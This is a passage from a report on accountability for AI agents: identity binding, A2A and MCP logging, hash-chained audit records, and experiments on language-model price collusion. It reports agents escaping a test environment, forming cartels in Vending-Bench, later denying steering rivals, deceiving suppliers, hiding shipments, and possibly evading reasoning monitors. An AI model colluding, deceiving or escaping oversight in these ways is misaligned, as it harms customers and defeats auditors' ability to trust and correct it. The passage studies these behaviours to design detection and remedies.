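Identity matters most after something has gone wrong. If nobody can trace an agent to a company, Ana has no one to complain about and authorities have no one to fine, so the penalty F in the earlier condition for a profitable coalition deters nobody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) gives this problem as a reason to build systems outside the agents. Its proposals include identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can bear responsibility, and certification, which lets others check claims about how an agent behaves.

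Lasting identities also make it possible to see patterns that a single $980 purchase would not reveal. If company A's agent accepted the first offer in 900 of 1,000 purchases from shops that use company B's agent, but in only 300 of 1,000 purchases elsewhere, somebody should investigate. Without reliable identities, the 2,000 purchases would look unrelated.

But Ana's agent could hold every credential described so far and still overpay. The shop's card would be signed, the token would identify Ana and each agent in order, and the purchase would fall within scope. Dissanayaka compares an agent to a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interest. OAuth can record that Ana appointed the agent, but it can't make the agent act in her interest.

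Narrower permissions don't solve this, because a permission that allowed only the best purchase would require Ana to know in advance which chair to buy. Company A could partly solve the problem with a rule that a program can check, such as having its order server refuse any chair that costs over 10% more than the cheapest of three quotes for chairs of a similar standard. If the cheapest quote were $800, the limit would be $880 and the $980 purchase would fail. An agent trying to close the deal could get around the rule by choosing two other expensive shops, so someone other than the agent should choose the shops.

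Permissions also restrain an agent only when its requests go through a server that checks them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, asked to solve a security benchmark, broke out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. AGNTCY blames the practice of tying authority to an agent rather than to a particular task. Task-based permissions might have limited what the agents could do with valid credentials, but those permissions wouldn't have stopped the escape, because the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

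### Could identity help colluders?

Members of a coalition need to recognise each other to reward favours and punish cheating. Suppose two agents can trade favours, and each expects their future dealings to be worth 2. An agent that accepts a favour and fails to return it saves 1. If its partner is certain to recognise it next time and refuse to deal, it loses 2, so it returns the favour. If the chance of recognition is 40%, it loses only 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 it saves, so it does better by cheating. A permanent, verifiable identity raises that chance to nearly 100% and makes the coalition more stable.

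This applies less to sellers who fix public prices, because they can respond to a price cut by cutting their own, even if they don't know who started it. Lasting identities are more useful for private favours and for schemes in which rivals take turns winning contracts.

Colluding agents may also manage without official identities. Even if visible identities were banned, two agents could recognise each other by a code phrase or shared secret. The ban would, however, prevent honest companies from linking purchases and spotting a pattern. It would probably hinder investigators more than it would hinder a determined coalition, though it might stop a coalition from forming between agents that would not otherwise recognise each other.

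One compromise is to let investigators, but not counterparties, link an agent's dealings. Company A could give Ana's agent a new code for every purchase and keep a sealed table that connects the codes. The shop couldn't tell that the purchases came from the same agent, but an auditor could reconstruct the history. Ana would lose any discount for loyal customers, and the shop would find it harder to exclude an abusive buyer. The scheme also works badly if the shop can still tell that the agent belongs to company A, because when all of the company's agents are copies of the same software, a sales agent can recognise its partner from the company alone.

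### Keeping Ana's name private

Identifying an agent can also expose its principal. If every token in the chain identifies Ana, company C, the carrier and their suppliers all learn that she is buying a chair. Each could combine this with her other purchases to build a profile of her. The list of agents may also reveal business secrets, such as which specialist company A uses.

Most of these companies don't need her name. The calendar server has to know whose calendar to open, but a traceable code would be enough for the furniture specialist. The actor-chain drafts similarly allow some of the earlier agents to be hidden from a service. This protects company A's supplier list but makes it harder for the next service to judge the whole chain.

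IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would apply selective disclosure to A2A's Agent Cards. The issuer signs a list of hashes of the card's entries instead of the entries themselves. The holder then reveals only the entries that a reader needs, and the reader checks that each one matches its signed hash. With the same technique, Ana's agent could prove that a real customer has authorised it to buy furniture, without revealing her name or the $1,000 limit that it disclosed in its earlier message.

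Selective disclosure protects Ana best while her agent is still comparing shops, because the shop that sells her the chair will need her delivery address.

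## Records of agent conversations and who can read them

Three weeks after buying the $980 chair, Ana notices the $800 one on the shop's website and complains to company A. The credentials used in the purchase may show which agents took part. Finding out what the agents told each other requires a record of the conversation, and neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that one exists.

### What A2A keeps

An A2A task can include a history of the messages the two agents exchanged, but the server, here the shop's sales agent, chooses which to save. According to the A2A Project's specification, messages sent before the task began may be missing. Clients must not rely on finding important messages in the history unless the two companies have agreed on this separately. Results are supposed to go into artifacts, so the $980 offer is more likely to survive than the conversation that led to it.

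Company A can ask the shop's server for the history later, but the server may return fewer messages than company A requested. It may also purge finished tasks, and the rules on task history set no minimum period for keeping them. Ana can't easily check the history herself, because a server must show each client only the tasks that client is authorised to see, and the client here is company A.

Some servers keep even less. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that the default task store holds everything in memory, so a restart erases it. Developers can set up a database instead. If the shop kept the default and restarted its server the night after the sale, Ana's task was erased long before she complained.

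Each company can also keep its own log. A2A's 2025 guidance for businesses advises both clients and servers to keep detailed logs of their interactions and audit trails of significant events. A2A does not require either company to show its log to the other.

### MCP and the end of its Logging feature

MCP has no equivalent of the task history for an ordinary tool call. When the sales agent queries the stock system for available chairs, the exchange is recorded only if one of them saves it. An earlier version of MCP's tasks for long jobs let a client list its past tasks, but the maintainers say they removed the list because servers couldn't limit it safely once sessions were gone.

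The July 2026 revision also deprecated Logging, a feature that let a server send diagnostic messages to its client, for example to report that a database connection had failed. This is not a loss for accountability, because the feature was never an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows a server to send the messages only with the response to a request that asks for them, lets the client keep or discard them, and bans personal information from them. The stock system could have used the feature to tell the sales agent about a fault, but not to record that the search was for Ana.

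According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the maintainers decided that standard logging tools did this job better and that the feature complicated every client and server for little benefit. Existing software can keep using it for now. According to the documentation for the protocol's Python software kit, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." For detailed records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open-source system for collecting logs and traces. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, welcomes the change because a company could then search every tool call its agents make. That would help the shop investigate its own sales agent, but it wouldn't give Ana or company A access to the results.

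### Following one request across several servers

A trace identifier is a code that one server passes to the next so that engineers can later match up their records. The July revision of MCP settled where the code goes, a convention that some software already followed, according to the Model Context Protocol. In the stock check, it might look like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
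}
```

The second group identifies the whole chain of requests, and the third identifies the step that made this call. If the stock system calls a warehouse, it passes on the second group unchanged and puts a new step code in the third. An engineer can then see that the warehouse request came from the sales agent's search.

A2A's 2025 guidance recommends passing trace identifiers between agents as well, but doesn't require it. Ghumare reports that builders complain about gaps in tracing because they have to set it up separately for A2A, MCP and any gateway in between. The shop might therefore have one trace of the conversation with Ana's agent and another of the stock check, with nothing to connect them.

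Even a complete trace isn't an audit trail. Nwodo and Garg point out that a trace records timing and structure rather than everything that happened, and that companies usually keep traces for only a sample of requests and only for a short time. If the shop keeps traces for 1% of its sales, it probably has none for Ana's purchase, but it would have about ten for a coalition involved in 1,000 sales. Sampled traces are therefore more useful for spotting a pattern than for settling one customer's complaint. Nwodo and Garg recommend keeping a separate, lasting record of every request, marked with the trace identifier so that investigators can match records from different servers.

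### Two innocent logs

Suppose both companies did keep good logs, and that Ana had told her agent to spend up to $1,000 but to prefer something cheaper.

| | Company A's log | The shop's log |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer wanted | A chair with good back support, up to $1,000, preferably cheaper | A chair with good back support, budget $1,000 |
| Suitable chairs | One, at $980 | Two, at $800 and $980 |
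| What happened | The agent accepted the only offer it received | The customer accepted the first offer |

Company A's log doesn't look suspicious because it contains no sign of a cheaper chair. The shop's log doesn't either, since sellers often show their better product to customers with large budgets, and the shop didn't know that Ana preferred to pay less. Only somebody with both logs can see that the shop had the cheaper chair Ana wanted, that the shop's agent didn't mention it, and that her agent never asked.

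The two logs still don't prove that there was a coalition, because a lazy shopping agent and an ordinary sales agent could have produced the same records. But an investigator who can combine the logs from many purchases can rule out some innocent explanations. If company A's agent accepts first offers unusually often from company B's agent, that might be because company B's shops tend to run out of cheap chairs. The investigator could check this against the shops' stock records.

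Reid and colleagues call this kind of gap a "broken attribution chain", which companies can close only by building shared infrastructure for their logs.

### What a useful record would contain

Nwodo and Garg propose that the record of each MCP request include at least the caller and the delegation chain, the tool and its inputs, any references to earlier calls, whether the request was allowed and why, the data used, the result, and the trace identifier. These fields would cover the stock check well, but they weren't designed for bargaining between two companies, so a record meant to expose coalitions needs more.

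| Entry | In Ana's purchase | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Principals and agents | A code for Ana, the shop, and both agents with their versions | Who may have lost, and which software was involved |
| Permissions | Furniture up to $1,000 | Whether the agents stayed within their authority |
| Messages from both sides | The request, the revealed budget and the offer | What the agents told each other |
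| Offers refused or never made | The $800 chair, and any quotes from other shops | What Ana could have had instead |
| Final terms | $980, delivery on Thursday | Whether the order matches the AP2 receipts |

Most business records leave out the fourth entry because companies have little reason to document a sale that didn't happen, but it is probably the most valuable one here. If Ana's agent had turned down an $820 quote from another shop before accepting $980, company A's own log would be enough to raise suspicion.

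The two companies also need to use the same definitions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "authorised", which may mean something different at each company. If the shop reserves the $800 chair for trade customers and marks it "unavailable", an investigator could wrongly conclude that it had sold out.

### Signed and hash-chained records

A company under suspicion might alter its log. To make this harder, it can include in each entry a hash of everything before it. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that computes a hash, then

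hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 41 in the shop's log is the request from Ana's agent, entry 42 is the stock check and entry 43 is the offer. If the shop later deletes the $800 chair from entry 42, h₄₂ changes, and so does every hash after it.

The shop could still recompute all the later hashes and present a consistent false log, but it couldn't do this undetected if somebody else already held one of the original hashes. For instance, the sales agent could attach h₄₂ to its $980 offer. Company A couldn't use the hash to read the shop's private records, such as the stock check. In a dispute, an auditor could ask for the shop's log up to entry 42 and check it against the hash company A received.

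Signatures add evidence of who wrote what. If each agent signs its messages and the other keeps a copy, the shop can't later deny having offered the chair at $980. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies in a shared marketplace sign the records of their own agents' actions and keep them in a common log that reveals any tampering. They note that a signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action happened.

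Neither method catches an entry that was false when it was written. A dishonest shop could record that the stock check found only the $980 chair, then hash and sign that entry correctly. Its supplier's delivery records might expose the lie, but an auditor would need a reason to look at them.

### Gateways as recording points

Records of an agent's conduct shouldn't come only from the agent. If a company sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway, the gateway can record each message before it leaves and each reply before the agent reads it. The agent can't edit those records unless it has access to the gateway's storage.

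Nwodo and Garg want gateways to record refusals as well as permitted requests. If a gateway blocks Ana's agent from sending her medical history to the shop, the shop has nothing to log, so the gateway may hold the only evidence of the attempt. Repeated attempts by one version of the agent would be a reason to examine that version.

A gateway records only what passes through it, so company A's gateway would miss the shop's stock check and any message that company A's agent sent by another route. The gateway also belongs to company A, whose practice of rewarding completed deals may have caused the problem. A marketplace is better placed to keep records, because its gateway could record the messages from both sides and the marketplace doesn't depend on either agent's score. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more from a $980 chair, so its records may also need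 an outside auditor.

### What Ana can see

Good logs are of little use to Ana if she never sees them, and she hired an agent partly to avoid reading long conversations. Company A could send her a short summary after each purchase:

> The desk chair with armrests costs $980, and your limit is $1,000. Your agent contacted one shop, received one offer, and did not ask for a lower price. You can cancel until 6 pm.

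The summary doesn't mention the $800 chair, which company A knows nothing about, but Ana can see from it that her agent hardly tried. Ordinary software should compile the summary from the gateway's records, because if the agent wrote it, it might report only that it had found an excellent chair within her budget.

Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, during which a transaction can be cancelled before it becomes final. They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before they commit, which gives their principals something specific to check. In one of their examples, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware instead of $10,000, then corrects the limit during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the agent had asked for confirmation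 just before the purchase, the company could have stopped it.

Such a request helps only if the principal can tell what it refers to. The July revision of MCP allows a server to question the user only while the server is handling a request from her or her agent, so Ana's software can show her which errand each question belongs to. Similarly, according to Ghumare, if Ana supplies a credential during one pause in an A2A task, the other agent must not assume that it covers later messages. A payment credential for the chair would therefore not automatically cover a $60 assembly fee added afterwards.

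### Openness towards rivals

More openness isn't always better, because the right amount depends on who is reading.

| Reader | Should be able to see | Should not normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her agent's messages, the offers it received and the final terms | The shop's costs or other customers' purchases |
| An auditor | Both companies' full records, including the stock check | Ana's name, unless the case requires it |
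| Rival sellers and their agents | Advertised prices | Private discounts, individual deals or each other's negotiations |

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that better-informed customers would make the firms compete harder. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for those grades instead rose by about 15–20% within a year of the first publication, and that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. Publication had probably made it easier for the firms to avoid competing on price, because each could see what its rivals charged.

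This was a before-and-after study of one product in one country, so we can't use it to predict how much the price of chairs would rise. But it fits Stigler's argument that secret discounts undermine collusion. A concrete firm that expects its rivals to read about a discount has less to gain from offering one. A public log of agents' deals could reduce the incentive to offer discounts in the same way.

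Publishing the deals late may not solve the problem in a small market. In the earlier model of repeated sales, three sellers who discount the future at 10% a year can sustain an agreement even if a price cut stays hidden for about four years. Publishing only averages may not solve it either, because when there are just three sellers, the other two may notice from a fall in the average that somebody has cut its price. In such markets, it would be safer to give individual deals only to an auditor and leave advertised prices public, so that shoppers can still compare them.

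### What the records miss

Storing agents' conversations is fairly cheap, but paying people to read them is not. If a company handles 100,000 purchases a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, it would need 625 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing a random 1% would take six or seven people. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and people can concentrate on complaints and unusual patterns.

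Detailed records also endanger the people they are meant to protect. Ana's conversation may include her address and the back injury that made her want a new chair, and anyone who stole company A's log would get similar details about all its other customers. Company A could delete the text after the complaint period ends and keep only the hashes. If Ana had saved her own copy, an auditor could still use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

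The shop should restrict who can read its records because it needs to keep its costs and its lowest acceptable price secret, but that is a poor reason not to keep records. An auditor investigating Ana's complaint needs to see the stock check and the rules for choosing an offer, not the shop's dealings with all its suppliers.

An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to record. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies review their own agents' reasoning text for signs of coordination, but warn against training an agent to avoid whatever the reviewers flag, because it may learn to collude in ways that are harder to detect. The reasoning text also doesn't always show what caused a decision. Company A's log might contain "this chair meets all the requirements", which is true of the $980 chair but doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking. Agents may also convey meaning to each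 other that a reader of the log misses.

When sellers keep prices high just by watching each other, there is no conversation to record. For these cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace monitor all its sellers' prices and look for ones that rise together. The marketplace would still have to tell collusion from an ordinary cause, such as a rise in the price of steel that makes every chair more expensive.

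## Experiments on whether language-model agents collude

Experiments can detect price collusion even when the logs contain no conversation between the agents. Because the researchers design the market, they know the price that competition would produce and can measure how far the agents' prices exceed it.

Ana can overpay in two ways, which need to be studied with different experiments. If every shop's sales agent refuses to sell an $800 chair for less than $900, she overpays by $100 however well her own agent bargains. If her own agent accepts a sales agent's $980 offer, she overpays even though the shops compete. Most of the experiments described here test the sales agents.

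### Two sellers who cannot talk

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how well each price has worked. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment with language models in 2024. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which builds on their work, reports that the language models colluded too, and sometimes settled on high prices faster than the older programs. Rewording the prompts changed how high the prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level. Prices also stayed high when the products differed in quality or demand varied at random.

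Those studies mostly matched agents with near-identical copies of themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests whether collusion survives when the sellers differ, as agents from different companies probably would. Each seller pays $1 for its product, and the sellers set their prices simultaneously each round. An agent sees its own prices, sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, its rivals' prices, and the plan it wrote for itself in the previous round. It isn't told how customers respond to prices, and it can't send messages.

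Customers follow a formula in which a cheaper seller attracts more of them, but not all of them. Seller i's share of the customers is

e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where pᵢ is its price and the sum covers every seller, including i. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. With two sellers and 1,000 customers, the formula gives these results:

| Price both sellers charge | Customers who buy | Profit per seller |
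|---|---|---|
| $1.47, the competitive price | 943 | $222 |
| $1.80 | 817 | $327 |
| $1.92, the monopoly price | 734 | $337 |

The researchers ran the market ten times with two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the sellers. This open model is small enough to run on their own computers. The prompt told both agents to value a dollar of profit in the next round at 95 cents today. In every run the sellers settled on a high price. It averaged $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and raises each seller's profit by 47%. A seller that cut its price to $1.61 while the other stayed at $1.80 would have earned more in that round, $364, so neither was charging the price that maximized its immediate profit.

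A game stopped when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The sellers met the 5% condition after 195 rounds on average. That count includes the 100 stable rounds, so they must have settled on their price around round 95.

Stable prices alone don't show collusion. When the researchers told both agents to consider only the current round's profit, their prices also became stable, but at $1.47. This comparison rules out the simplest explanation other than collusion, that the model can't work out a competitive price. In separate checks where the prompt included the demand formula, the model came within 5% of the best price in at least 42 of 50 trials.

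The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written reasoning. One agent wrote that pricing slightly below its rival would avoid a price war. The researchers don't treat these remarks as proof of why the agents set the prices they did. They also leave open whether the model worked out the strategy or recalled it from economics texts in its training data. The result for customers is the same either way, but a remedy that works in one case might fail in the other.

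### Sellers with different aims, data and software

The researchers then changed one of the two sellers at a time, again with ten runs for each pair.

| The two sellers | Rounds until stable | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 159 | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
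| Both patient, one model less than half the size of the other | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | Never | $1.51 | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | Never | $1.58 | 8% |

For the last two pairs, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round, averaged over the runs.

The company that writes the prompt sets the agent's **patience**. A shop that needs cash this month might tell its agent to maximise immediate sales, while a larger rival asks for long-term profit. In the experiment, this difference in patience cut the markup by more than half. However, the impatient agent placed no value on future profit, which is more extreme than any normal business. A smaller difference, such as one seller valuing next round's dollar at 95 cents and the other at 85 cents, would probably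 disrupt collusion much less.

Hiding prices from one seller had a larger effect. In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 because it had nothing to respond to. The other seller tried a higher price, saw no reaction, and eventually settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. This fits Stigler's argument about secret discounts. In the earlier example of two sellers who earn 10 each from high prices and 5 each from low ones, the discount factor needed for collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if the chance of detection falls from 100% to 25%.

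The result supports the earlier advice to hide individual deals, but not advertised prices, from rival sellers. But hiding prices removed only part of the markup. Both sellers, including the one undercutting the other, still charged more than $1.47.

Pairing models of different sizes hardly changed the final price, but the sellers took more than twice as long to reach it. In one run, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one gradually moved towards it. The researchers conclude that a difference in ability can even help collusion, because one seller leads and the other follows.

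Both models in this comparison came from the same family, and the researchers gave them the same kind of prompt, so the result doesn't show that agents from different companies can collude just as easily. A shopping assistant from Google and one from OpenAI differ in their training, instructions and surrounding software, none of which the comparison varied.

The Q-learning pairs differed much more. The researchers first trained Q-learning programs against each other, then matched one with a language model. The language model tried to encourage cooperation by holding its price steady, but the other program kept jumping between prices, and the two never reached a stable agreement. The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage companies to use a variety of pricing methods, since sellers that can't interpret each other's signals find it hard to collude.

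Customers don't necessarily get competitive prices, though. With the program that was still learning, even the cheaper seller ended 8% above the competitive price. That markup was slightly higher than in the pair with unequal data, which did reach a stable price. Encouraging companies to use a variety of methods would also do little if most of them moved to language models anyway.

### More sellers

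Stable prices took longer to emerge with more copies of the same patient agent. Three sellers needed 208 rounds on average and four needed 542. Five did not reach stable prices within 1,000 rounds in any of their ten runs. The agents' written reasoning also became more defensive, shifting from confidence about matching each other's prices in groups of three to concern about being undercut in groups of five.

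The published markups are 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All of them are measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers should compete harder, and the demand formula gives a lower competitive price for each larger group. Measured against those prices, the markups are higher than the published ones.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Markup |
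|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The three sellers' price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist that owned all three products would charge under the same formula. A fifth seller helps customers but does not fully protect them. Five sellers did not settle on a shared price, yet even the cheapest of them charged about 15% above the competitive price.

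The test for stable prices is also harder for a larger group to pass, because a single stray price restarts the count. If each agent randomly strays once in 500 rounds on average, two sellers have a 67% chance of completing 100 rounds without a stray price, while five have a 37% chance. Some of the delay in larger groups may come from this rather than from a greater temptation to cheat. A run of 1,000 rounds may also have been too short for five sellers, but each full run already took two to three days of computing.

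### GPT-5-mini and the wrong kind of high price

The researchers repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, using five runs for each condition. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price. The average fell to $2.00 when one agent was impatient and to $2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. The researchers take this as confirmation that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

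Prices did fall, but the $2.31 average is well above the monopoly price of $1.92, high enough to drive away customers. If both sellers charged $2.31, only 367 of 1,000 customers would buy and each seller would earn $240, barely more than the $222 each would earn by competing. At $2.00, each would earn $333. Measured by profit, the mixed pair was much better at colluding than the two patient agents.

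Two impatient agents made the opposite mistake. They charged about $1.05 and each earned a profit of about $25, compared with $222 at the competitive price. GPT-5-mini seems to have responded to "patient" with very high prices and to "impatient" with very low ones, without finding the most profitable price in either case. Companies and regulators can't assume that a more advanced model will behave more like the sellers in an economics textbook.

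Both of these models are much weaker than the strongest available in October 2026. The experiments show that language models can collude without talking to each other, but the markup in this market is weak evidence of the markup that current agents would charge for chairs.

### Sellers who can write to each other

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, gives its agents much more freedom. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end. In the multiplayer version, called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

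In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used those emails to organise a cartel. Claude World reports that it recruited Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that the four agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. After its rivals raised their prices, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

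Compared with the pricing experiment, this is more direct evidence that agents from different companies can collude. Models from three developers joined the same agreement, although nobody had trained or instructed them to work together. But they had orders to maximise profit at all costs, according to the title of Futurism's article. A shop that told its agent to obey competition law might get a different result.

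Later versions of the simulation produced cartels with other models, though not with all of them.

| Models | What Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices and divided up markets, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed price collusion |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs |
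| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

The games with Opus 5 show how quickly these agreements can break down. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 and took so many customers that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the price the next day, and GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

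Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Customers are better off when cartel members cheat than when the cartel holds, but agents that cheat can still keep prices high between price wars. Opus 5 also used wholesale sales to discipline its rivals. It offered them a discount only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. The discount resembles a side contract because it privately rewarded each rival for keeping to an agreement that hurt customers.

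The agents sometimes recognised that they were doing something wrong. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but still proposed price floors and a division of products among the sellers.

In reasoning reproduced in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion might get it reported, then justified similar conduct by noting that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message. The main doubt about these results is that an agent that knows it is playing a game may treat a cartel as a legitimate move, as many people treat secret alliances in a board game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, he answers that people generally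 know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

The small number of runs is another limit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in business simulations separate from Arena, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The result justifies investigating Fable 5, but it doesn't establish that the newer model is more inclined to collude.

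The most recent result is encouraging but rests on even fewer games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026, reports that none of the three models colluded in four games. A group of agents that forms a cartel in one game out of three, on average, would still get through four games without one about 20% of the time. The result therefore makes frequent collusion less likely but doesn't show that the new models never collude.

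The models also misbehaved without colluding. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better terms from suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Rules against coalitions would not have prevented this, and a developer who checks only for cartels could miss it.

### Does talking make the difference?

The two lines of research show that agents can raise prices with or without a conversation, but not how much the conversation adds. The pricing experiment and Vending-Bench use different models, markets and instructions, any of which could also explain a difference in their prices.

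Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which Andon Labs suggests is one reason it colluded more often. Each of its emails was also more than twice as likely to be used for coordination. If both figures describe the same runs, Fable 5 sent at least about twelve times as many emails about coordination. But a model more inclined to collude will send more emails to arrange it, so the emails may be as much a result of that inclination as a cause of the collusion.

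A cleaner experiment would keep the models, prices and instructions fixed and change only the channel between the sellers. The pricing experiment would be easy to adapt. Its average prices varied so little between runs that ten runs with messages and ten without could probably reveal a difference of four cents on a price of $1.80.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of A2A or MCP either. That would require comparing agents that use the protocol with otherwise identical agents that use ordinary messages. The format of the messages may matter very little once two sellers know each other, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed only email to propose a price floor. A protocol helps more when sellers first have to find willing partners among many strangers.

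Vending-Bench leaves out that step. It puts a few rivals together, tells them that the others are also AIs and gives them a way to write to each other, so the coordination cost C in the earlier condition for a profitable coalition is close to zero from the start. The simulation can show whether agents will collude when it is easy, but not how many more coalitions would form if a protocol made coordination easier. A useful experiment might place 30 sellers in a market, let only some of them use a shared directory, and count the cartels that form in each group.

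Experiments could also usefully vary whether agents know which models they are dealing with. The agents in the Opus 5 games wrote under human names and didn't know which model was behind each name. They still made agreements, so agents can collude without recognising copies of themselves. Recognising a copy might make an agreement last longer, but these games could not test that.

### A buyer's agent that sides with the seller

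Vending-Bench also gives some evidence about buyers' agents, because each model has to buy its stock from suppliers, some of which try to overcharge it.

Futurism quotes Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. In one case it paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, and in another it paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. The supplier gained and the agent's principal lost, just as in Ana's purchase. But GPT-5.1 gained nothing from overpaying, since its score was its bank balance, so it looks like a bad buyer rather than a member of a coalition.

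Other models deceived suppliers to benefit their principals. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. Claude World reports that this claim was false and won Opus a 40% price cut. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September were also willing to deceive suppliers. None of this suggests that buyers' agents and sellers' agents naturally favor each other.

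The scoring probably explains much of the difference from Ana's case. A Vending-Bench agent scores well when it buys cheaply, which is also what its principal wants, whereas Ana's agent and the sales agent are both scored on completed deals. Vending-Bench doesn't reward both buyer and supplier for completing a deal, so its results can't show how two agents would behave under that incentive.

The web page test suggested earlier could be extended to find out. Researchers would give a shopping agent the same two chairs under four conditions. It would find them either on a web page or through a sales agent, and it would be scored either on the money it saves or on completed deals. They might get average overpayments like these, which are invented for illustration:

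| How the agent is scored | Chairs on a web page | Chairs offered by a sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved for Ana | $5 | $40 |
| Completed deals | $10 | $150 |

The first $5 comes from ordinary mistakes. The sales agent adds $35 even when the shopping agent tries to save money, perhaps by being persuasive or hiding the cheaper chair. A reward for closing the deal adds another $5 when there is no sales agent. These effects come to $45, so the remaining $105 of the $150 comes from combining the sales agent with the reward, and a coalition would produce a large remainder like this.

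Researchers would also have to prevent the sales agent from withholding the $800 chair, because Ana's agent may overpay under either score if it doesn't know about the cheaper chair. They could instruct the sales agent to reveal both chairs whenever a customer asks for alternatives. The test would then show whether Ana's agent asks.

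## Experiments on rules and monitoring that reduce collusion

Competition authorities have long experience with human cartels, and some of their methods may also work on agents. Idowu and colleagues sort these methods into five families and propose a version of each for AI systems. Their paper doesn't test the proposals, but other researchers have tried several of them in simulated markets.

| Family | Precedent among people | Version for agents |
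|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | In 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for dividing up markets and agreeing not to poach each other's staff | Lower the agent's score, remove its tools or bar it from the market |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | The first cartel member to confess escapes its fine | Spare the first agent that reports, or pay other agents for evidence |
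| Monitoring and auditing | Authorities screen public tenders for suspicious bids | Log messages and actions, then audit suspicious cases and a random sample |
| Market design | Container shipping companies had to stop announcing non-binding future prices | Sealed offers, restricted messages, delayed data and new sellers |
| Governance | Independent advisers sit in on the evaluation of construction bids | Keep the team that tunes an agent away from the collusion detector, and rotate the models that oversee it |
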